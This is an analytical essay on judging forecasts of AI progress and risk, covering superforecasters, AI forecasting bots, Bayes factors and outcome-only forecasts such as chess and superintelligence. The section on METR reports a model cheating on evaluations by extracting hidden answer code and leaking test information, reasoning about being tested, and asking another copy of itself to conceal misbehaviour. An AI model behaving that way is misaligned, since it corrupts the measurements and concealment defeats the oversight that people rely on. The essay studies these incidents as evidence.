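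The first explanation is less convincing because the forecasters made their predictions over several years. According to Astral Codex Ten, superforecasters fell short every year, so by 2026 they had several years of misses to learn from. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. The post lists this forecast among the failures. A rival who had said 20% would have scored two bits higher on that question. One such miss is weak evidence, but forecasters who keep missing in the same direction after seeing their earlier misses have probably not corrected their method enough.

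A scenario is harder to grade than a list of probabilities. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, tells a detailed story about how AI might soon surpass people. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, credits it with anticipating the growth of AI coding and spending, and something like the later dispute in which the US government blocked the release of an AI system. He adds that its authors were very uncertain about the timing and built the story around the year they thought most likely. These matches are encouraging, but a long story has many chances to match something. To grade it properly, a reader would list every dated claim, including those that failed, and compare the results with those of a forecaster who only extended the trends of early 2025.

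### Whether AI forecasters know more

AI forecasters are usually language models that search the news, break a question into parts and combine several estimates. They are convenient to compare with a person who has a wide model, because they work from public information and can answer hundreds of questions.

Until recently, AI models did worse than good human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the Brier score of one leading model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 as of October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap has since narrowed quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on Metaculus contests between a team of AI forecasters, or "bots", and the site's Pro Forecasters, who are among its best human forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

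| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2025 the Pros clearly forecast better than the bots. By summer 2026 the difference between the teams was tiny compared with its variation from question to question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in about 93 or 94 of every 100 contests. This doesn't prove that the teams were equally good, and four of the ten Pros still finished individually ahead of every bot. The bot team also included only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a bot chosen at random would have been a much weaker rival.

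ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, provides another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was about 0.15. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

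Half of ForecastBench's questions are about numbers such as prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets, and for these the AI systems can see the market's price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so the system may have done little more than copy them. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), supports its worry. Dominus examined the 527 forecasters tested by August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median forecast and one of Cassi's systems came closest.

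An AI system that copies a market price shows no independent knowledge, which matters when we are measuring how good AI systems are at forecasting. It matters less when we are judging a person's wide forecasts, because the price was public. If she says 50%, the market price implies 80%, and the market's forecasts keep scoring better than hers, then a better forecast was freely available to her.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how well AI would forecast. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could overtake its community of human forecasters by April, but in May, ordinary models without extra forecasting software were still slightly behind. In early summer, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer tournament. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial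 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

It is unclear how far this skill extends to questions about AI risk, many of which are conditional. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. The systems have also underestimated AI progress, much as human superforecasters have. According to the institute's experts, asking the systems to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve this, because they then raise all their estimates without working out what would follow. For now, someone with a good theory of AI could plausibly outdo the systems on such questions, and could prove it by answering the same ones.

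### Whether forecasting is near its ceiling

If human forecasters have already learned nearly everything that can be known about the future, their remaining uncertainty is aleatoric (due to chance) and not their fault. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will soon transform the world, predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple tools. They think chance causes most of the remaining error. They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration, so a small AI lead would leave room for argument about who was right.

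The blogger Scott Alexander discussed this prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He disagrees with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI but couldn't decisively refute this claim, so he proposed using it as a test. If AI forecasters stop improving at about the level of the best humans, people may be near the limit in other skills too. If they keep improving at their recent rate, they should be well ahead of the best humans by the middle of 2027. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

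Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but rejects the wider lesson. He co-wrote a 2010 study comparing prediction markets with very simple statistical models at predicting American sports and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller for sports and 6% smaller for films. He thinks most things people want to forecast are like next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly better than humans at forecasting. In AGI Friday he compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Nobody would conclude that AI is harmless because it can't beat people at Candy Land, and he expects AI to far surpass people at most other tasks.

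Alexander answered in August, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that sport is an unusually bad guide. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched so that the winner isn't obvious. In the sports data, prediction markets improved on a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, the Pro Forecasters improve on it by 0.13, so they have already found much more that is predictable in world events than the study found in sport. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at forecasting at about 70%.

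Alexander also estimated how much better a forecaster could get. On a scale where an average person scores 0, a professional superforecaster 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100, he used three analogies to guess where AI might stop. If AI's gain over the best humans resembled the gain of prediction markets over simple models, it would reach 56. Analogies with an elite forecasting team and with chess gave 65 and 85. If a market put the chance of an event at 50% and the event was going to happen, forecasters with these three scores would on average put it at 54%, 56% and 62%. He calls parts of this calculation "napkin math".

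If he is roughly right, even a distant ceiling would change individual forecasts very little. Someone who gives an average of 54% to the outcomes that occur gains at most about 0.11 bits per question over someone who says 50%. She would need around 40 questions to build up odds of 20 to 1 in her favour, or about 14 if her average were 62%. So an honest 50% on a typical geopolitical question would not look foolish, however the debate about the ceiling is settled.

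The Metaculus results up to December 2026 don't show whether Alexander or his opponents are right. The bot team's improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 was far too small to distinguish from luck. We would expect scores near zero if bots had reached a ceiling at the human level, but also if they were passing that level on their way up. Over the next few seasons, the scores should stay close to zero if there is a ceiling and become clearly positive if the bots are still improving.

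AI may be more predictable in principle than elections are. Alexander suggests that a sufficiently brilliant person who understood both AI and economics might know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, the uncertainty in today's wide forecasts on that question is mostly epistemic. The critics would still need to find a forecaster who has that knowledge.

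### METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol

People can also be uncertain about what an AI system can do today. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system can complete half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

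GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
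| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Time horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so the width of an interval can sensibly be measured in doublings. An interval of 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings. An interval of 13 to 11,400 hours spans almost ten, and its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR's interval for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, which spans a little over two doublings.

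This width comes partly from missing data. After excluding the cheating attempts, METR had no results for several of the long tasks that would have shown where the system begins to fail. Anyone with only the remaining results would have been almost as uncertain, so the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours was an honest description of that evidence. METR could narrow it with more long tasks and better protection against cheating.

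More data would not remove the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, though, because both figures come from the same runs, scored with different rules for cheating. The intervals don't reflect this gap, since METR calculated each of them for one way of scoring. A person who predicts the time horizon of next year's systems therefore has to say in advance how she would score cheating, or she could later claim she was right if either figure matched her prediction.

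METR's opinion was much more precise than its widest interval suggests. It considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it knew the long-term trend in AI capabilities and had seen other test scores from OpenAI. From these it concluded that the system was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the review changed none of its conclusions. A reader who quoted only "13 to 11,400 hours" would greatly understate what METR knew. She should ask for and score the forecast that uses everything the forecaster knows.

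### Capability trends and particular behaviours

A time horizon combines results from many tasks, so unexpected successes and failures partly cancel out. This helps explain why the trend has been regular enough for METR to rely on. A forecast of a particular behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on tests, lacks this advantage. The behaviour may depend on one training decision or one sentence in the instructions. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a system cheats.

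GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities were about where the trend suggested, in METR's judgement, but METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. A forecaster who took the highest earlier cheating rate as an upper limit would have been wrong. One case can't show that behaviour is generally harder to predict than capabilities. To find out, we would ask forecasters to predict each new system's time horizon and cheating rate, with the prompts fixed in advance, and compare their predictions with a baseline that repeats the previous system's figures. If forecasters beat the baseline on time horizons but not on cheating, wide forecast ranges for cheating would be justified for now.

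Rare failures are hard to predict even when testers can run the system. Suppose they run an agent 1,000 times and it never sabotages its user's work. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate 1,000 runs would have a 5% chance of showing no sabotage. If customers then use the agent a million times, there could be anywhere from zero to about 3,000 incidents. A forecaster who gives that range is reporting what the tests support. A rival could do better by finding out what triggers the failure, or by testing the situations where it is most likely, and then the wide range would no longer be good enough.

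Tests also become less informative if a system can tell that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the system tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. But METR said it could become more worried if future systems misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

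METR treated the visible misbehaviour as good news about monitoring, so it can consistently treat its absence as possible bad news without counting every result as a sign of danger. A system that has become honest and one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour would produce the same clean test results. METR says that outsiders can't tell the two apart with a traditional evaluation before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An outsider without that access can reasonably give a wide forecast of hidden misbehaviour, but a developer has much less excuse for doing so.

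## Judging near-term results when rival risk models agree on them

A precise forecast that comes true is not evidence for one risk model over another if both gave it the same probability. In this invented example, two models both give a probability of 0.8 to an AI developer reporting in 2027 that its agent broke into another organisation's systems. Under the first model, such break-ins are early signs of a loss of control, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 20%. Under the second, they are early faults that engineers will fix, and the chance is 0.1%. The Bayes factor between the models is 0.8/0.8 = 1 if a developer reports a break-in and 0.2/0.2 = 1 if none does. A reader who began the year with odds of 1 to 4 for the first model therefore ends it with the same odds in either case.

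The report can still test each model against a third forecast, even though it doesn't test the two models against each other. If a third forecaster gave the report a 30% chance, its arrival would favor both models over that forecaster by 2.7 to 1, and its absence would favor the forecaster over both models by 3.5 to 1.

### An argument about testability

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, complained that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rarely offer new predictions about what will happen before AI causes disaster, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that a theory is testable only relative to another theory. Two theories are testable against each other if people expect to find evidence that would shift the odds between them. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events for now, neither side can test its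 view against the other's, so the complaint applies equally to both. Kokotajlo added that the pessimists had disagreed with most people, who thought that general AI would not arrive in their lifetimes or that it would behave like a tool rather than an agent. The pessimists' near-term predictions matched only those of optimists who expected the same kind of AI but a better outcome.

Martin Randall, another participant in the discussion, replied that testability is not symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he will never return, but no finite wait can refute the theory that he will. Randall also compared three theories about the sky. The first implies that it is green, the second that it is not green, and the third that it "could be green or not green". Looking up could refute the first or the second, but not the third.

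Kokotajlo answered that a theory of the Second Coming presumably gives it a small probability of happening tomorrow, so each day without it counts slightly against the theory. He thought that anyone who calls the third theory untestable is implicitly comparing it with a rival that also leaves the sky's colour open. If the rival had predicted blue, a blue sky would count against the third theory. He also pointed out that even mainstream cosmology would be unfalsifiable under the strict definition, which requires an observation that logically contradicts the theory. Cosmology allows a minuscule chance that random fluctuations could produce any experience. Randall thought cosmologists could deal with this by stating a background assumption that they are not such a fluctuation.

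Kokotajlo is right about the Bayes factor. The factor for one model over another is the inverse of the factor for the second over the first, so if a result cannot favor the pessimists over the optimists, it cannot favor the optimists either. But his replies to Randall assume that each theory comes with probabilities. If a believer gives the Second Coming a 50% chance of happening in the next thousand years and it doesn't happen, the likelihood of her theory is halved. A believer who gives no dates loses nothing, because her theory is vacuous about timing. The third theory of the sky is vacuous in the same way.

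Randall is right that theories differ in how much they risk, and a reader can see this without naming a rival. This affects Barnett's complaint. If both camps gave the break-in an 80% chance, it is unfair to blame only the pessimists for the lack of a test. If the optimists gave 80% and the pessimists gave no number, only the optimists risked a bad score, and only they deserve credit against the forecaster who said 30%. Before calling two models indistinguishable, a reader should check that both made a forecast and that the forecasts agree.

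Randall illustrated this with the institute's first blog post, from 2007, which suggested that an AI could make money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. He thought these claims had aged very well, and that few people had accepted them at the time. But an AI without charisma in 2025 would not have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic.

Kokotajlo was frustrated with how the debate had developed. As he told it, the pessimists claimed that general AI was coming and that it would kill everyone, and everyone else denied both claims. Once evidence for the first claim had built up, the others accepted it and then dismissed the second as unfalsifiable. His complaint has some force. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives 80% to "no powerful AI soon", 15% to "powerful AI soon, and it is safe" and 5% to "powerful AI soon, and it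 is deadly". AI then advances at a speed that had a probability of 0.1 under the first view and 0.8 under each of the other two. Her probabilities become 33%, 50% and 17%. She should now be more than three times as worried as before, even though the safe view is still three times as likely as the deadly one.

The pessimists can therefore claim that events have made their conclusion more probable, but not that events support it more than the safe view. Another participant compared the pessimists to physicists who correctly predicted the Higgs boson but wrongly expected a further theory, supersymmetry, to explain its mass.

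### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one near-term question on which they differed, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms they had reached after an exchange in November 2021. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and most other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed public test. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Yudkowsky rejected the Grand Challenge's rule that the program must be public before the first day of the contest, and stood by his figure for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano invited him to name a higher number, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he won, and later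 treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

Just before the July 2025 contest, no AI had reached a gold-medal score, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Days later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had done so. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. One reader of Christiano's post doubted that this met the bet's standards yet, while another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording. A prediction market on the question eventually resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

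Christiano had calculated in advance that Yudkowsky would gain one bit if he won and lose an eighth of a bit if he lost. With a gold medal, the Bayes factor is 0.16/0.08, or 2, which is one bit. Without one, it would have been 0.92/0.84 in Christiano's favor, or about 1.1, which is 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky stood to gain more than Christiano because he had given a higher probability to a result both men thought unlikely.

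One bit is weak evidence. A reader who had considered Christiano's view of AI four times as credible as Yudkowsky's should now consider it twice as credible. Even if 16% were the right probability for every question in a series like this, it would take about 87 questions, on average, to build up odds of 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. His 16% was also not a good forecast compared with others. A forecast of 50% would have beaten it by 1.6 bits, and one reader of the post who said 30% beat it by 0.9.

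Even one bit may be too large an update. Christiano first wrote that an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, but he withdrew this as a recommendation after a reader called it far too strong. The reader proposed a factor of about 1.05. One reason to update less is that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking about a mathematics contest, while an observer wants to compare their models of AI. If Yudkowsky's 16% didn't follow from his model, his success is weak evidence for the model.

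Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3. He said he would also take a gold medal as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. But he warned that it would be only weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate.

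He separately gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem six under his rules. OpenAI's model could not solve problem six, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. A model can win a medal by solving the easier problems, so his doubts about the hardest ones may have been sounder than his doubts about gold.

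### A search for near-term disagreements

Two people had found one suitable question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger search, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023. It included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

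The sceptics and the concerned participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the project, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Several people who changed their minds credited events outside the project, such as governments' response to GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

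The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, most of which would be settled by 2030. The table gives the two groups' median forecasts for four of these. The Bayes factors, calculated here from those medians, are for the concerned group over the sceptics. The last column shows how far, in bits, a reader who trusts both groups equally should expect the odds to move.

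| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor if yes | Factor if no | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will US party supporters be sharply divided over AI's priority? | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The question on AI coding | 65% | 70% | 0.93 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Will evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Will the US require tests before AI systems are deployed? | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 | 2.54 |

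The groups agreed about party politics and nearly agreed about coding, so news on either subject can hardly favor one group. They disagreed strongly about compulsory testing, and the answer will shift the odds on which group forecasts better by a factor of at least four. But the median member of each group would not change their estimate of catastrophe, whichever way the question is settled. Concerned participants may understand American politics better or worse than the sceptics, but that has little to do with whether AI will kill people. For a question to be useful, the models must disagree about the answer, and the answer must depend on the part of each model that produces its forecast of harm.

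The question about self-replication came closest. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which the study combines into 22%.

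Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap after 2030 should average 21.48 points, down about 5% from 22.7. Weighting the two rounded gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either figure, learning the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks should narrow the disagreement by only about one point.

This reduction occurs only because Blake and Yael disagree about the near term. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Blake had also given the finding 31.5%, both would have expected an average later gap of 22.7 points, the same as now. The expected gap shrinks because the combined probability is lower than Yael's, which gives more weight to the result that would reassure her.

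The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and they spent no more than about ten minutes on most questions. They may also have missed some of the better questions. The sceptics' low starting probabilities limited how much they could expect to learn, since someone at 0.1% cannot consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which leaves open what evidence would persuade those people.

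### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

Even if single questions can't separate the models, the best near-term forecasters might share a view of the long run. The institute could check this because its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had collected both near-term and long-run forecasts from the same 169 people between June and October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters persuaded the other side much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

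By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares participants' accuracy on these 38 with their long-run estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of existential risk, so their record gives no reason to prefer worried forecasters over unworried ones, or the reverse.

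That result is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. If all 169 participants counted equally, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck on 38 questions would make any real link between skill and opinion harder to detect. The questions also covered far more than AI, including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Many concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules that assumed no change, or continued the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. Someone could therefore score well by expecting little to happen, whether or not they understood advanced AI.

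Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same accuracy overall, but each group did better on some subjects. Experts were more accurate on AI, as shown above. Superforecasters were more accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, with a median forecast of $4.50 per kilogram against the experts' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50.

The tournament also included a question about the Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the gold medal that AI achieved in 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The resulting Bayes factor of 3.7 favors the experts' view of how fast AI improves at mathematics, but not necessarily their view of extinction, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control.

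### Finding questions on which the models differ

When rival models make the same near-term predictions, near-term results don't change the odds between them. Pessimists cannot cite events as evidence against optimists who also expected them, and optimists cannot cite the absence of disaster against pessimists who expected none yet. Suppose instead that the worrying model gave a 2% chance of catastrophe this year and its rival gave 0.1%. A safe year would multiply the worrying model's odds relative to its rival by about 0.98, so halving them would take about 36 such years.

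One way to find a better question is to start with the premise on which the models disagree. In the institute's collaboration, concerned participants gave an 88% probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and sceptics gave 90%. They disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A forecast of next year's test scores doesn't directly address any of these disagreements. A better question would be whether agents keep pursuing a forbidden goal after their developers have trained them to stop, if the two models imply different answers.

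Each side can also look for events that the other model makes more likely. Yudkowsky named three that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano replied by offering a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying. They found no clear disagreement about anything that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled in time.

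Models that agree on each question may still disagree on combinations of outcomes. In another invented example, two models each assign an 80% probability to a serious break-in by AI agents and 80% to agents resisting shutdown in tests. The events are independent in one model, but in the other they stem from the same underlying tendency, so either both occur or neither does.

| Result | Independent events | Common cause | Bayes factor for a common cause |
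|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 64% | 76% | 1.2 |
| Only one happens | 32% | 8% | 0.25 |
| Neither happens | 4% | 16% | 4 |

A reader could learn nothing about which model is better from either event alone, but seeing both could change the odds by a factor of four. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts that depended on several results at once, so they could not detect such disagreements. A reader can look for them by asking what each side would expect *after* a given result, just as a second toss can separate a fair coin from an unfamiliar one when the first cannot.

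Past events may also favor one model over the other. Bensinger argued that most of what people know comes from checking ideas against earlier experience, and that trusting only forecasts written down in advance discards that knowledge. But each side may fit its model to a history it already knows. If neither past events nor near-term results favor one model, the reader can still examine the models' assumptions and compare their simplicity, as Kokotajlo recommended. These judgments belong in the prior odds, and neither side should present them as a test that its model has passed.

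## Judging models that forecast the outcome but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about how AI development would end, but not about how it would get there. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) with methods like today's, every human will die. One of its three parts tells how a fictional AI called Sable might cause this, but the argument doesn't depend on that story. Critics find the forecast suspicious because it is vague about everything people could check soon and definite only about the end, but people make sound forecasts of this kind every day.

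### The airport and the chessboard

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had started from another part of the city. His confidence depends only on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads.

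His other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player can only guess either man's next move by picking the best move she can find, so she would make the same forecast for both in any given position. Her belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability she gives to his winning, but it still has content because Mr. G might win.

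One reader of the post thought there was nothing strange about being able to predict an outcome but not the path to it. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat cancels the effect of each disturbance, just as a driver who misses a turning corrects for it by taking the next one.

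Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to AI on the page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* in their book's online supplement. They point out that they couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of an AI that acts in the real world. The smarter it is, the harder it is to predict its actions, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. A footnote adds that someone's best guesses about the moves don't fully capture her beliefs about who will win.

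### How the end can be more certain than the steps

Chess ratings make the comparison exact. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 800 points this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the best human rating ever as 2882, so the real gap is slightly larger. The post adds that the human's one point in a hundred games would almost certainly come from two draws. Stockfish would therefore win about 98% of the games and draw the rest.

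Suppose a spectator watches Stockfish play 40 turns, and at each turn she gives three plausible moves a probability of one third each. Even if she learns the opponent's moves as they happen, her probability for Stockfish's whole sequence is 1 in 3^40, or about 1 in 12 billion billion. She loses 1.6 bits on every move and 63 bits over the game. If Stockfish wins, she loses only 0.03 bits on her 98% forecast of that result.

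The two forecasts are compatible because "Stockfish wins" covers an enormous number of games, whose tiny probabilities add up to a large one. The thirty questions discussed earlier worked the same way, with a wide forecast for each answer and a narrow one for the total. Similarly, nobody can predict every bounce of a pinball, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and someone who knew the probability of each bounce could calculate this.

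However, the weak chess player can't calculate the winner from her probabilities for the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, explains why. Someone thinking about an agent smarter than herself is in a state of Vingean uncertainty, in which she becomes less confident about its exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that no one could write his story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence.

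The article compares Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the probabilities the spectator assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves. Her forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

To simplify, suppose that one of the three plausible moves at each turn is a fatal mistake. A strong program always avoids it. RandomBlue chooses it a third of the time, so its chance of getting through 40 turns without a mistake is (2/3)^40, or about one in 11 million. The spectator can't tell which move is the mistake, so she gives each of the three a probability of one third, whichever program is playing. If she could work out all the consequences of the rules of chess, she would know which moves were mistakes, and her forecasts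 for the two programs would differ starting with the first move.

Calibration on the moves can't show whether a player has this knowledge because, as Arbital notes, anyone who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance is certain to be well calibrated. Her forecasts of the result can show it, and so can how she revises them during the game. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should conclude that the move is stronger than it looked and expect to do worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should expect to win sooner. Someone who forecasts only the outcome may therefore have to revise that forecast along the way.

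### What supports the confidence in chess

These examples show that a model can leave the steps uncertain and still forecast the outcome precisely. Whether a particular model's precision is justified depends on what supports the forecast.

| Support for the forecast | Stockfish against a person | A friend's drive to the airport | Superintelligence against humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Thousands of games | Many similar drives | None |
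| The agent's goal | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Measure of the outcome | Fixed by the rules | Clear | Clear for extinction, less so for "loss of control" |
| Starting position | Equal forces | A working car and open roads | Humans control nearly all resources |

A track record matters most when a forecast gives an exact probability. To be 95% confident from results alone that a chess program wins more than 99% of its games, we would need to see it win 299 in a row. Chess programs have played far more games than that. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so comparable confidence that it would win has to come from an argument about why.

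A player's starting position also matters. The same post on Stockfish describes a "fortress", a position in which White has extra rooks but no way to use them, while Black can move his king back and forth until the game is drawn. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. The post concludes that an AI could take over the world without being better than people at everything. But the example also shows that the 0.99 figure applies to games from the usual starting position. Nobody would give Stockfish 0.99 against the world champion if it had to start without its queen and both rooks. In a conflict with AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, factories and armies, and no rating system measures how large an advantage that is.

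Superior skill doesn't always help. Arbital accepts that in a very simple, closed domain people may already know the best play, so nobody can be superhuman at it. Noughts and crosses is one example. The real world is more complicated, which leaves more room for both skill and chance. A reader's comment at Understanding AI quotes the writer Gwern's argument that chaos can help someone who wants to steer events. Small disturbances have large effects in an unstable system, which makes it hard to predict but also means that a small push at the right moment can redirect it. This makes it plausible that a superintelligence could get its way in an unpredictable world, but doesn't establish how often it would.

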